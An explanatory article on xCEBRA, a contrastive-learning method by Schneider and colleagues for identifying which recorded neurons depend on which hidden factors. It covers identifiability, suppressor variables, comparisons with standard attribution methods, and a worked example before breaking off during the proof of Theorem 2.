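# xCEBRA, the method of Steffen Schneider and colleagues for attribution maps of time-series data

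## The problem xCEBRA addresses and the work it builds on

xCEBRA is a machine-learning method for analysing time series. It estimates which recorded signals depend on which hidden factors behind the data. Schneider, González Laiz and colleagues (2025), in *Time-series attribution maps with regularized contrastive learning*, introduced it mainly for neuroscience, and they supply a proof that the answer is correct under stated assumptions.

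The need for a method like xCEBRA comes from the size of modern neural recordings. Two-photon microscopes and Neuropixels probes (thin shanks carrying many electrodes) can follow hundreds or thousands of neurons at once (Schmors, Gonschorek and colleagues, 2025, *TRACE*). Experimenters who record that many cells in a moving animal often train a neural network to compress several hundred firing rates at each moment into a few numbers. These numbers can track the animal's behaviour closely, but the network is nonlinear and does not directly show which neurons are related to which number. Linear methods such as principal component analysis are easier to interpret because each component is a weighted sum of the neurons' activity, but the process that produced the data may not be linear.

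xCEBRA trains the compressing network in a way that ties its outputs to the true hidden factors. It then uses the network's derivatives to work out which neurons each factor drives.

### A rat in an arena

Suppose a rat forages in an arena while electrodes record 300 of its neurons and a camera tracks its position. Some of the neurons are place cells, which fire when the rat is in a particular spot. Others are grid cells, which fire at many spots in a regular lattice. A third group has firing rates that vary with the rat's speed or head direction. At each time step, the recording is a list of 300 firing rates, written x.

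Those 300 rates depend on far fewer quantities: the rat's position, its speed, the direction it faces, and perhaps something no instrument measures, such as its alertness. Each of these is a *latent factor*, a hidden variable of one or more dimensions that helps generate the recorded data. Position is a single factor with two dimensions. The symbol z denotes the list of all latent dimensions, which has five entries in this example.

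An *auxiliary variable* is a measured quantity tied to a latent factor, such as the camera's reading of the rat's position. Alertness has no auxiliary variable in this example, so any method that accounts for it must find it in the neural data alone.

The *mixing function* g turns latent factors into recorded data, x = g(z). This function is unknown, but the theory assumes that it is injective, meaning that two different latent states never produce the same pattern of firing. Otherwise, no analysis of the firing could tell those states apart. The *encoder* f is the trained neural network, which maps in the opposite direction, from the 300 firing rates to an estimate of the five latent dimensions.

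The *Jacobian* of a function is the matrix of all partial derivatives of its outputs with respect to its inputs at one point. For g it has 300 rows and five columns. The entry in row i and column j, ∂xᵢ/∂zⱼ, is the rate at which neuron i's firing changes as latent dimension j changes and the other four are held fixed. A cell that responds only to speed has zeros in every column except the speed column. An *attribution map* is a table with the same layout, and its 1,500 scores here measure how strongly each neuron is related to each latent dimension. Someone who knew g could compute the map from its Jacobian, but an experimenter has only the encoder. The encoder's Jacobian has five rows and 300 columns, so xCEBRA has to invert that matrix to get the map.

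### Contrastive learning

*Contrastive learning* trains the encoder to place related samples close together and unrelated samples far apart, without requiring it to reproduce the recording. A sample here is the list of firing rates at one moment. Training pairs a reference sample x with a related sample x⁺ to form a positive pair, and with other samples x⁻ to form negative pairs. The negatives are usually moments drawn at random from the whole recording.

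The user decides what "related" means, which gives the method most of its flexibility. If the user chooses time alone, two neighbouring time steps form a positive pair, on the assumption that a rat's state changes little in a fraction of a second. If the user chooses position, the procedure picks a random moment and adds to the rat's position a change in position that the rat made at some other time. It then searches the recording for the moment when the rat was nearest to the resulting position, and pairs that moment with the first. The two moments may be many minutes apart, so the encoder can do well only by extracting information about position from the neural activity.

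The training objective is a loss called InfoNCE. Let ψ(x, y) be the similarity that the encoder gives to two samples: it maps both into the latent space and compares the results, for instance by a dot product or by the negative of their squared distance. For one reference sample the loss is

ℓ = −ψ(x, x⁺) + log Σ exp ψ(x, x⁻)

where the sum runs over the N negative samples. The first term falls when the positive pair becomes more similar. The second falls when the negatives become less similar to the reference, and because of the exponential, the negatives that lie closest to the reference dominate it. One can think of the task as a quiz in which the encoder must pick the one true partner out of a crowd.

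With 1,000 negatives, an encoder that gives every pair the same score has a loss of log 1,000, or about 6.9, whatever that score is, because the constant cancels between the two terms. If the encoder scores the positive pair at 5 and every negative at 0, the loss drops to about 1.9. Chance level for N negatives is therefore log N, and a model trained on an auxiliary variable unrelated to the neurons stays at that level.

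### Why a good fit is not enough

Two encoders trained on the same recording can both reach the lowest possible loss and still learn different latent dimensions. For example, the first encoder's two outputs might be a rat's position along one wall, p, and its speed, s, while the second encoder's outputs are (p + s)/√2 and (s − p)/√2, which is the first pair rotated by 45 degrees. Rotation leaves every distance and dot product unchanged, so a loss that depends only on these is the same for both encoders.

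For predicting behaviour, the choice of encoder does not matter, because a decoder that finds the most similar past moments and averages the rat's position over them gives identical answers with either one. It does matter when a scientist asks which neurons belong to which dimension. In the first laboratory's coordinates, a pure speed cell is connected only to the second dimension. In the second laboratory's coordinates, pure speed cells and pure position cells are all connected to both dimensions. From the same data and with equally good models, the first laboratory would report two separate populations of neurons, while the second would report that all the cells encode a mixture of position and speed.

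*Identifiability* is the property that every model fitting the data perfectly gives the same result, up to a stated ambiguity. Guarantees differ in how much ambiguity they allow. "Up to a linear transformation" means that multiplying one model's latent dimensions by some fixed matrix gives the other's, which permits the rotation just described. A tighter guarantee might allow the dimensions only to be reordered and separately rescaled. For attribution, the ambiguity has to be small enough to leave the pattern of connections unchanged. xCEBRA uses auxiliary variables partly to keep different factors from mixing.

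The usual attribution methods in computer vision, which score the pixels behind an image classifier's decision, have no such guarantee. They describe the model rather than the rat that a neuroscientist wants to understand.

### From independent component analysis to CEBRA

The guarantees come from nonlinear independent component analysis. Independent component analysis tries to recover separate source signals from recordings in which they are mixed. In the nonlinear version, the mixing function g can do more than compute weighted sums of the sources. The aim is to find a function f that undoes g without knowing g.

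Aapo Hyvärinen and Hiroshi Morioka published practical ways of doing this from the time structure of the data in 2016 and 2017. Hyvärinen, Hiroaki Sasaki and Richard Turner followed in 2019 with a more general result. Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues (2021) summarize it in *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process* as showing that the problem is solvable as long as the sources are independent of one another given some auxiliary variable. In the rat's case, the camera's record could be that variable.

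Zimmermann and colleagues, with Steffen Schneider as one of three joint first authors, extended this line of work to ordinary networks trained with InfoNCE, a loss already widely used for images and speech. They argued that, with unlimited negative samples, the loss becomes a cross-entropy, which measures the mismatch between the true distribution of positive pairs in the latent space and the distribution that the encoder implies. An encoder that minimises this mismatch must produce outputs whose distances correspond to those between the hidden states. A map that preserves distances in this way must be linear, possibly with a constant shift. Hence f(g(z)) equals z up to a linear transformation, so the encoder has inverted the mixing function without being given it.

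The proof assumes that the latent factors are spread evenly over their space, and that the probability of a positive partner falls with distance in a form that matches the similarity measure in the loss. Real data will seldom meet these assumptions exactly. Zimmermann and colleagues still found that the encoder recovered the factors well in experiments that broke the assumptions, sometimes severely. This is encouraging, though the proof does not cover those cases.

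Schneider, Lee and Mathis (2023) brought the approach to neuroscience with CEBRA, published in *Nature* as *Learnable latent embeddings for joint behavioural and neural analysis*. Their main addition was letting users build positive pairs from behaviour, time, or both. In the hybrid mode, some latent dimensions follow the auxiliary variables, while others follow time alone and capture what the measured behaviour does not explain.

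One of their datasets came from four rats running back and forth on a track 1.6 metres long, with between 48 and 120 recorded neurons per animal. CEBRA decoded the rats' position with a median error of about 5 cm, compared with the 12 cm that Ding Zhou and Xue-Xin Wei had reported for pi-VAE, an earlier method that explicitly models how latent factors generate neural activity. When the position and direction labels were shuffled, the error rose to 44.7 cm, so the labels were not just imposing a track-like shape on unrelated data. After a linear fit, CEBRA's latent spaces also matched across rats better than those of the competing methods. Such agreement is expected if the latents are identifiable, although two models can agree and both be wrong.

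CEBRA also worked on other animals. In a monkey reaching in eight directions, it recovered the path of the hand with an R² of 88%, compared with 74% for a regression that used all the neurons directly. From the visual cortex of mice watching a film, it identified what was on the screen with more than 95% accuracy, both when a guess had to fall within one second of the true frame and when it had to fall in the right scene. Other groups have since used CEBRA. *Psychedelics align brain activity with context*, for example, applies the time-only variant to human brain scans.

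All these results show how much information about behaviour the latent space retains, but not which neurons that information came from. Schneider and colleagues acknowledged this in their discussion, writing that "there remains a gap in our understanding" of how the latent spaces relate to computation at the level of neurons.

### The xCEBRA papers and software

Schneider, González Laiz and colleagues made the first attempt to close that gap later in 2023 with *Identifiable attribution maps using regularized contrastive learning*, a paper at a NeurIPS workshop on self-supervised learning. Their method, RegCL, already had the two central parts of xCEBRA, a penalty on the size of the encoder's Jacobian and the inversion of that Jacobian after training. They tested it only on synthetic data and left real recordings to future work. Schneider's 2024 conference poster, *Identifiable attribution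 maps with contrastive learning*, added data from simulated cells of the entorhinal cortex, the brain region where grid cells occur, and from grid cells recorded in live rodents.

The full paper came out in the proceedings of the AISTATS conference in May 2025, under the name xCEBRA and with Anastasiia Filippova as a fifth author. It reprints the workshop version's two tables of synthetic results with the same numbers, and adds a more careful definition of a correct map and experiments on simulated and real neurons. Schneider and colleagues remark that the 2019 algorithm of Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner could in theory give a tighter guarantee than theirs, recovering each factor up to reordering and a separate one-to-one relabelling. However, they note that it would require stricter conditions and more complicated training.

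Steffen Schneider wrote a doctoral thesis under Matthias Bethge in Tübingen and Mackenzie Mathis at EPFL in Lausanne. ELLIS's *Beyond the Thesis with Steffen Schneider* describes CEBRA as the culmination of that work. Schneider now leads the Dynamical Inference Lab at Helmholtz Munich. The xCEBRA paper's list of contributions credits the theory to Schneider, the concept to Schneider and Mathis, and the experiments to Schneider, Filippova, Rodrigo González Laiz and Markus Frey.

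The code is part of the open-source CEBRA package for Python. It was added in the first alpha of version 0.6.0, according to the release notes collected in ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of cebra*, and the stable 0.6.0 followed on January 17, 2026. The latest release is 0.6.1, which pepy.tech's *cebra* dates to May 30, 2026. The same page lists about 100,000 total downloads, including automated ones. The package has been under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence since version 0.4.0. Schneider and Mathis hold a patent on the underlying dimensionality reduction, awarded in December 2025, and the CEBRA project page refers licensing questions about it to EPFL.

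## What makes an attribution map correct

People use the word "attribution" for two different questions: which inputs affect a trained model's output, and which recorded signals a hidden factor affects in the world. Most attribution methods address the first question, while xCEBRA addresses the second. The answers can differ even in a linear problem with two inputs, so we cannot assume that a network that decodes a rat's speed relies on speed cells.

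### The two-channel example

Suppose an experimenter records two channels of brain activity. A signal of interest, s, reaches only the first channel. A distractor, d, such as the heartbeat, reaches both, so the channels record x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d. The best decoder of s subtracts the second channel from the first, because x₁ − x₂ = s. Its weights are 1 and −1, so it relies equally on both channels, although s has no effect on x₂. Anyone who reads the weights as a map of where the signal occurs will wrongly place it in both channels.

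Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, used this example to warn brain researchers about a common way of reading classifiers. They also gave a case in which the misleading weight is the larger one. Two experimental conditions differ only in the average of channel 1, but the noise in the two channels is correlated. The correlation with the condition is 0.83 for channel 1 alone and 0.04 for channel 2 alone. The optimal linear classifier reaches a correlation of 0.92 by giving channel 2 twice the weight of channel 1. A surgeon who used these weights to choose where to cut could remove the wrong tissue. The same weights would be fine for a brain-computer interface, which only needs to decode accurately.

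Haufe and colleagues call a model that computes the recording from the hidden factors a forward model, and one that computes the factors from the recording a backward model. The mixing function g is a forward model and the encoder f is a backward one. For linear models, they proved that each backward model has exactly one corresponding forward model, if the leftover noise is uncorrelated with the decoded factors:

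A = Σₓ W Σ_ŝ⁻¹

Here W contains the decoder's weights, and Σₓ and Σ_ŝ are the covariance matrices of the channels and the decoded factors, respectively. With a single factor, the formula gives each channel's covariance with the decoder's output, divided by the variance of that output. If s and d are uncorrelated, the formula gives the correct values, 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂.

Haufe and colleagues add that the pseudo-inverse, a generalised inverse for matrices that are not square, does not in general give this result when there are fewer factors than channels. In the two-channel case, the pseudo-inverse of the row (1, −1) is the column (½, −½), which still connects s to x₂. A decoder that recovers both s and d has a square weight matrix, whose ordinary inverse gives the correct values, 1 and 0. xCEBRA's own score, the inverted neuron gradient, comes from a pseudo-inverse, so its encoder has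 to account for distractors as well as the factor of interest.

### Suppressor variables

Statisticians call an input like x₂, which improves a prediction without carrying any information about the target, a suppressor variable. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) contrasts it with a confounder, which creates a statistical association between the target and another input by influencing both. Attribution methods do not distinguish suppressors from confounders.

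Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give a medical example. Suppose a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Because normal blood pressure depends on age, a good model will use the patient's age to correct the reading, and an attribution method will then assign importance to age. Haufe and colleagues propose a minimum requirement, the statistical association property, under which a method may give an input non-zero importance only if that input is statistically associated with the target. Gradients, Integrated Gradients, Shapley values and several other popular methods do not meet this requirement in general.

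The 2013 correction works only for linear models. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) extended it with PatternLocal, which fits a linear approximation to the model around one data point, then measures how the nearby data vary with that approximation's output. In one test, the label was the sign of s₁s₂ and the three inputs were s₁ + d, s₂ − d and d. Three standard methods assigned substantial importance to the third input, whereas PatternLocal brought its score almost to zero.

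### The ground-truth attribution map

Schneider and colleagues define correctness through the mixing function g. The *ground-truth attribution map* has a zero wherever the Jacobian of g has a zero. In the two-channel example, the entry for x₂ and s is zero because ∂x₂/∂s = 0, and the other three entries are non-zero. The definition does not involve the encoder, so a map that describes the encoder perfectly can still be wrong.

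A map for a whole recording has to combine many moments. When a rat is far from the spot where a place cell fires, a small step does not change the cell's firing, so the derivative with respect to position is zero. The cell is unconnected to position only if the derivative is zero everywhere the rat goes.

The xCEBRA definition differs from statistical association. Suppose the rat tends to run faster through the middle of the arena. A place cell that fires in the middle will then fire more when the rat runs fast, so its firing will be associated with speed. But changing the rat's speed at a fixed position does not change the cell's firing, so the entry for speed in the ground-truth map is zero. A method could link this cell to speed under the Haufe group's requirement, but the link would be an error under the xCEBRA definition.

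The definition covers only whether a connection exists, not how strong it is. One reason is that hidden factors have no natural units. If one encoder represents speed in metres per second and another in centimetres per second, their derivatives differ by a factor of 100, but any derivative that is zero for one is zero for the other. More generally, contrastive learning recovers the factors only up to a linear transformation. This transformation can change the size of the derivatives, but as long as it does not mix separate factors, it cannot connect a neuron to a factor that does not affect that neuron. For a factor with several dimensions, such as position, the guarantee applies only to the factor as a whole, because a rotation can still mix its axes.

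Schneider and colleagues relate this yes-or-no framing to *Towards Rigorous Interpretations* (2021), in which Afchar, Hennequin and Guigue noted that definitions of a "relevant" feature were inconsistent, partly because researchers usually have no true attribution to compare against. Afchar and colleagues based their own definition on a relaxed form of functional dependence, which is whether one quantity is a function of another. They computed true attributions for synthetic datasets and found that some established methods gave wrong solutions even after optimisation. xCEBRA keeps the emphasis on a clear binary relationship and applies it to hidden factors and recorded signals.

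This framing doesn't distinguish weak connections from strong ones, so a neuron whose firing barely changes with speed counts as much as one whose firing changes a lot. The user also has to choose a threshold below which a score counts as no connection, because estimates from real data are almost never exactly zero.

### What other attribution methods measure

Schneider and colleagues compare xCEBRA with four common approaches, all of which start from a trained model f.

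The *gradient*, or neuron gradient, is the derivative of the model's output with respect to each input. It is faithful to how the model responds to a very small change at one point. *Integrated Gradients* averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline b, often all zeros, to the actual input x, and multiplies the average by the distance travelled:

φᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (b + α(x − b)) dα

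The scores add up to f(x) − f(b), so the method is faithful to the difference between two outputs of the model. *Shapley values*, which come from cooperative game theory, split the same kind of difference among the inputs. They are computed by adding the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging how much each one changes the output. The user must choose values to replace the inputs not yet added, such as zeros or values shuffled from other samples. *Feature ablation* removes one input at a time and records the change in the output, so it is faithful to the model's dependence on that input while the rest stay in place.

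The table shows the results of these methods for the decoder x₁ − x₂ at a moment when s = 2 and d = 3, so x₁ = 5 and x₂ = 3. The baseline and the replacement for missing inputs are both zero.

| Method | Score for x₁ | Score for x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | −1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 5 | −3 |
| Shapley values | 5 | −3 |
| Feature ablation | 5 | −3 |
| The 2013 correction by Haufe and colleagues | 1 | 0 |
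| Derivative of the recording with respect to s | 1 | 0 |

The first four rows are all correct about the decoder, and all give x₂ a nonzero score. The agreement between Integrated Gradients, Shapley values and ablation is special to linear models. If a model multiplies two inputs that both equal 3, ablation gives each input a score of 9, because removing either one takes the output from 9 to 0. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values give each input 4.5, so that the scores add up to 9, and the gradient gives each 3.

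Attribution methods designed for time series mostly refine ways of explaining a model's predictions. Jonathan Crabbé and Mihaela van der Schaar's Dynamask, which the xCEBRA paper calls "Dynamax", learns a mask that can cover parts of the input without meaningfully changing the model's prediction. According to Schneider and colleagues, Dynamask also defines the correct mask through non-zero gradients, but it uses the gradients of the trained model. ContraLSP adds contrastive learning and also uses the inverted mask during training. WinIT extends perturbation to dependencies across several time steps. All three methods are faithful to a model's predictions, and Schneider and colleagues suggest that these methods' more advanced masks might improve on the simple averaging in xCEBRA.

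CoRTX's technique is closer to xCEBRA's. It uses contrastive learning to train a second model to approximate how an existing model responds to perturbations, and its developers give bounds on the error between the two. The method is therefore faithful to the existing model. If that model were the true inverse of the mixing function, CoRTX would explain something very similar to what xCEBRA explains, but a researcher would first have to find the inverse.

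### The case for explaining the model

There are good reasons to want a map of what the model uses. If the second channel in the example fails and reads zero, the decoder outputs s + d instead of s. An engineer responsible for the device needs to know that it depends on x₂, and the ground-truth map for s would not show this. Someone auditing a hiring system likewise wants to know how that system uses an applicant's sex or race, regardless of how those attributes relate to job performance. Gjølbye and colleagues built PatternLocal around the model's output because using the true labels "would explain the task, not the model".

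Haufe and colleagues accept in their 2024 paper that a developer may only want a list of the inputs a model uses, for instance to prune the rest. They argue that an auditor needs more. A hiring model might use a protected attribute to favour one group or to remove that attribute's influence from another input, and a single importance score does not distinguish the two uses. They also object to the usual test of an attribution method, which removes the highly rated inputs and checks whether the model's performance falls. Removing a suppressor lowers performance, so a method that rates it highly passes the test. The high rating is correct for an engineer's purposes, but a scientist would be mistaken to take it as evidence about the brain.

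The auditor's case also depends on attribution maps describing the model accurately, and there has long been reason to doubt that they do. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed a "sanity check" that replaces a network's learned weights with random ones. A map that explains what the network learned should then change, but some popular methods produced much the same map with random weights.

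More recently, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs using 4,800 images of each. In one version of the data, 80% of the dog images and 20% of the cat images carried a translucent watermark; in a second, half of each did; and in a third, none did. The networks trained on the first version had learned to use the watermark: their score for separating the classes, on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer indicated the animal. Yet five attribution methods highlighted the watermark in test images almost regardless of which version a network had learned from. The watermark's presence in the image explained more than 45% of the variation in the importance given to that area, while its role in training explained at most 3%. The maps looked like the output of a simple edge detector. This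 bias may not carry over directly to neural recordings, which have no visual edges, but the experiment is a serious problem for anyone using these methods to find out what an image model has learned.

### What the impossibility theorems cover

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that attribution methods can fail to show how a model depends on its inputs if they are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over a baseline. It is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input's score depends only on that input's function. Integrated Gradients and SHAP, a widely used version of Shapley values, have both properties.

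A user may want to know whether a model's output rises or falls when one input increases slightly from its current value. By the theorem, if the class of models is sufficiently flexible, no test based on a complete and linear attribution can guarantee better results than random guessing. The proof keeps the model's behaviour near the input fixed and changes the function further away. Because the attribution also depends on the model's output at the baseline, these changes can give it any value. Two models can therefore behave in opposite ways near the input and receive the same attribution.

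The failure also occurs outside contrived models. Bilodeau and colleagues showed that, for a simple family of polynomials with random coefficients, the attribution and the slope differ in sign more than a quarter of the time. In experiments with neural networks on real data, SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance. Plain gradients did better on some simple tabular data, but not on images. As a remedy, Bilodeau and colleagues suggest defining the question precisely and then running the model many times on altered inputs.

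These theorems concern the behaviour of a given model, so they do not apply to xCEBRA's central claim, which is about the process that generated the data. The inverted neuron gradient also has no baseline and does not satisfy completeness. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the ordinary gradient can reliably detect whether a model is sensitive to small enough changes in an input. They also leave room for methods that make strong assumptions about the data or the training, which is how xCEBRA gets its guarantee. None of this shows that the guarantee is right, but it affects how to read the comparison with other methods, because Integrated Gradients and Shapley values were designed to divide up a model's output, while the xCEBRA experiments score them on finding connections in the mixing function.

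Most newer work on guarantees also concerns the model rather than the world. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, regard the use of Shapley values in explainable AI as provably lacking in rigour, and survey alternatives based on formal logic. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, address the problem that an imperceptible change to an image can drastically alter its map without changing the prediction. They bound how much their own maps can change, and report stability about 47 times better on average than the next-best method. But a stable map can still be wrong about the world. For example, a method that always gives x₂ a weight of −1 is perfectly stable.

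In *On the Properties of Feature Attribution for Supervised Contrastive Learning*, Arrighi et al. (2026) study classifiers trained to place examples of the same class close together. This training resembles xCEBRA's supervised mode, but the paper defines attribution as scoring the features behind a single prediction, so its attributions again describe the model.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey, warns against confusing attribution with causal effects. Gradient-based scores become causal only under assumptions about how the data arose, which researchers rarely state and which are even less often true. Schneider and colleagues do state their assumptions, so others can debate whether a particular recording satisfies them. They also describe their method as a form of "causal discovery". That description holds only if the equation x = g(z) correctly describes how the neurons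 come to fire, because xCEBRA analyzes the recording without intervening on anything.

### Explaining artificial networks

In the abstract of the xCEBRA paper, Schneider and colleagues hope that the method will help people understand "decision-processes within neural networks", but they report no experiment of this kind. One could record the activity of an artificial network's internal units while it processes a sequence, and treat those units like the rat's neurons. In some ways this would be easier than working with a rat, because the experimenter could record every unit without measurement noise and change a unit's activity directly to see the effect.

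But the two questions would again have different answers inside the network. xCEBRA could at best show which units vary with a hidden factor. Later layers might not use a unit that varies with the factor, and another unit might, like x₂, help cancel a distractor without varying with the factor. To find out which units contribute to a decision, a researcher would still need to test how the network's output depends on them.

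## How xCEBRA recovers the map and why the proof works

xCEBRA trains an encoder to recover the latent factors while keeping its derivatives small, then inverts those derivatives to estimate the Jacobian of the mixing function g. A case with three neurons and two latent dimensions is small enough to work through by hand. Let z₁ be a rat's alertness, which no instrument measures, and z₂ its speed, which a camera records. These quantities and the firing rates are deviations from an average, so they can be negative. The neurons respond as follows:

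x₁ = 2z₁

x₂ = z₁ + z₂

x₃ = 3z₂

The Jacobian of g, J_g, has rows (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 3). A correct attribution map has to recover its two zeros, which mean that neuron 1 has no connection to speed and neuron 3 has none to alertness. Real mixing functions are usually nonlinear, so their Jacobians change over time, but the same algebra applies at each moment.

### Training the encoder

The user first splits the encoder's last layer into G groups of outputs, one group for each latent factor. The groups share all the earlier layers. In the example, alertness and speed get one output each, while a factor like position would get two.

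Each group has its own positive pairs. For the speed output, the procedure matches moments by the camera's speed readings, as it matched them by position in the earlier example. Users can also build pairs from discrete labels, such as running direction. This option dates from CEBRA's 2022 preprint, *Learnable latent embeddings for joint behavioral and neural analysis*.

Alertness has no auxiliary variable, so its pairs are adjacent time steps. But adjacent time steps are also similar in speed, so these pairs alone would not stop the alertness output from tracking speed. In their synthetic experiments, Schneider and colleagues therefore apply the time-based loss to all the outputs together, and the loss based on the auxiliary variable only to that variable's group of outputs. At most one group can rely on time alone, because two such groups would have identical positive pairs and training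 could not separate them.

The full regularized contrastive loss is

L(λ) = E[ Σᵢ ( −ψᵢ(x, xᵢ⁺) + log Σⱼ exp ψᵢ(x, xⱼ⁻) ) + λ‖J_f(x)‖² ]

The index i runs over the G groups and j over the N negative samples, which all groups share. The expression in round brackets is the InfoNCE loss for one group, with the similarity ψᵢ computed from that group's outputs. The last term is the penalty, where J_f is the encoder's Jacobian and ‖J_f‖² is its squared Frobenius norm, the sum of its squared entries. E is the average over the samples drawn in training, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

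Training starts with λ = 0. In the synthetic experiments this phase lasted 2,500 steps, each on a batch of 5,000 samples.

### Checking the fit

Before raising λ, the user checks that the contrastive loss has settled meaningfully below its chance level, log N. The justification is a result about the best possible similarity function. With unlimited negative samples, this function is

ψ*(x, y) = log [p(y|x) / q(y|x)] + C(x)

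where p(y|x) is the probability of drawing y as the positive partner of x, q(y|x) is the probability of drawing it as a negative, and C(x) is any quantity that depends only on the reference sample. The lowest possible loss is log N minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between p and q, a measure of how much the two distributions differ.

Suppose the positive partner is drawn uniformly from the tenth of the recording in which the rat's speed was closest to its speed at the reference moment. The divergence is then log 10, or 2.3. With 1,000 negatives, even a perfect encoder can reduce the loss only from 6.9 to 4.6, because about a hundred of the negatives match the reference as well as the true partner does. The fit can therefore be perfect even when the loss is far above zero.

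Theorem 1 covers the opposite case, in which the auxiliary variable is independent of the latent factors. If a user trains on a list of random numbers, choosing a partner by those numbers is the same as choosing a moment at random. Then p equals q, the divergence is zero, and the loss stays at log N. The best similarity function depends only on the reference sample. Since measures such as squared distance are symmetric in the two samples, the similarity must be the same for every pair, so the encoder maps all the data to a single point. This collapse is easy to see in a plot of the outputs.

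The theorem rules out only variables that are independent of the latent factors. A variable that tends to rise with speed would also bring the loss below log N, even if no neuron responded to it. Passing the check is a reason to continue training, but it does not show that the user chose the right variable.

### Raising the penalty

The user then raises λ as far as possible without raising the contrastive loss above the minimum it reached in the first phase. In the synthetic experiments, λ rose to 0.1 over another 2,500 steps, and training continued to step 20,000. On its own, the penalty would be smallest for an encoder with constant output, whose derivatives are all zero. The contrastive loss prevents this outcome because the similarities have to match the log ratio above, which fixes the scale of the outputs.

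The penalty is necessary because many encoders fit the data equally well. In the example, every possible state of the rat satisfies

3x₁ − 6x₂ + 2x₃ = 0

so all the recorded samples lie on a plane in the three-dimensional space of firing rates. One encoder that recovers both factors exactly is

ẑ₁ = (20x₁ + 9x₂ − 3x₃)/49

ẑ₂ = (−2x₁ + 4x₂ + 15x₃)/49

A simpler encoder ignores neuron 2 and uses ẑ₁ = x₁/2 and ẑ₂ = x₃/3. It gives the same outputs as the three-neuron encoder for every sample on the plane, so their contrastive losses are equal. The outputs differ only for combinations of firing rates that never occur. If the rates move off the plane by (3, −6, 2), which is perpendicular to it, the three-neuron encoder's outputs do not change, while the two-neuron encoder's outputs change by 3/2 and 2/3.

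The data determine an encoder's slope only along the surface they lie on. Any slope off that surface increases the Jacobian penalty without improving the fit. The squared norm of the Jacobian is 0.361 for the two-neuron encoder and 0.306 for the three-neuron encoder, the smallest possible for an encoder that recovers these two factors exactly.

### Inverting the Jacobian

After training, xCEBRA computes J_f at every time step and takes its pseudo-inverse, J_f⁺. If the rows of J_f are linearly independent, J_f⁺ = J_fᵀ(J_f J_fᵀ)⁻¹. For an encoder with 300 inputs and five outputs, this formula requires inverting only a 5 × 5 matrix. The entries of J_f⁺ are the inverted neuron gradient.

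The table gives each neuron's scores for alertness and speed, in that order.

| Map | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True Jacobian of g | (2, 0) | (1, 1) | (0, 3) |
| Three-neuron encoder, neuron gradient | (0.41, −0.04) | (0.18, 0.08) | (−0.06, 0.31) |
| Three-neuron encoder, inverted neuron gradient | (2, 0) | (1, 1) | (0, 3) |
| Two-neuron encoder, neuron gradient | (0.50, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0.33) |
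| Two-neuron encoder, inverted neuron gradient | (2, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 3) |

The neuron gradient of the three-neuron encoder has no zeros. Neuron 3 does not respond to alertness, but the encoder uses it to subtract the effect of speed from neuron 2, so neuron 3 is a suppressor variable. Inverting this encoder's Jacobian restores both zeros exactly. Inverting the two-neuron encoder's Jacobian wrongly disconnects neuron 2 from both factors. A correct map therefore needs both the penalty and the inversion.

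Here, a user could still tell real connections from absent ones with the neuron gradient by ignoring every score smaller than 0.07, but a threshold would not work for all slopes. If neuron 3 responded to speed with a slope of 1 instead of 3, the neuron gradient of the smallest exact encoder would give neuron 1 a false speed score of −0.22, twice the size of neuron 2's true alertness score of 0.11. Any threshold that removed the false score would also remove the true one.

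As in the two-channel example, the encoder must also account for factors the user does not care about. If someone trains it on speed alone, the smallest exact encoder is the single row (−2, 4, 15)/49, and its pseudo-inverse is (−0.4, 0.8, 3). The correct speed column is (0, 1, 3), so the result wrongly connects neuron 1 to speed.

The error arises because inverting the single row gives the true speed column minus the part that overlaps with the alertness column. The columns overlap because neuron 2 responds to both factors. If neuron 2 responded three times as strongly to alertness, neuron 1's false score would be −0.46 and neuron 2's true score only 0.31. Hybrid contrastive training addresses this problem with its time-only outputs.

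### From single moments to one map

To get one map for the whole recording, Schneider and colleagues add up the absolute values of J_f⁺ over time and count a connection wherever the sum exceeds a threshold ε. In their workshop paper, they had used the theory to derive a different rule, which takes the largest absolute value at any moment. With perfect estimates the two rules would find the same connections, since both give zero only if the derivative is zero throughout. But a single bad estimate can determine the maximum, whereas a sum averages out much of the error, and in practice the maximum performed considerably worse.

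The median performed about as well as the mean, but in principle it can miss a connection. If a place cell's firing changes with position in less than half of the recording, the median of its correct scores is zero.

Schneider and colleagues recommend choosing ε by standardizing the scores and cutting at zero, which puts the threshold at the average score. This is convenient, but unless all the scores are equal, some connections will fall below the average even if every neuron responds to the factor.

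### The proof of Theorem 2

Theorem 2 states that, if the data follow the assumed model and the encoder minimizes the regularized loss with unlimited samples, the zeros of J_f⁺ match those of the ground-truth map. The proof in the appendix starts from

f(g(z)) = Bz

where B is a block-diagonal matrix, with one square block for each factor and zeros everywhere else. The theorem as printed in the main text has g(f(x)) = Bx instead, which cannot be right: in the example x has three entries and B has only two columns.

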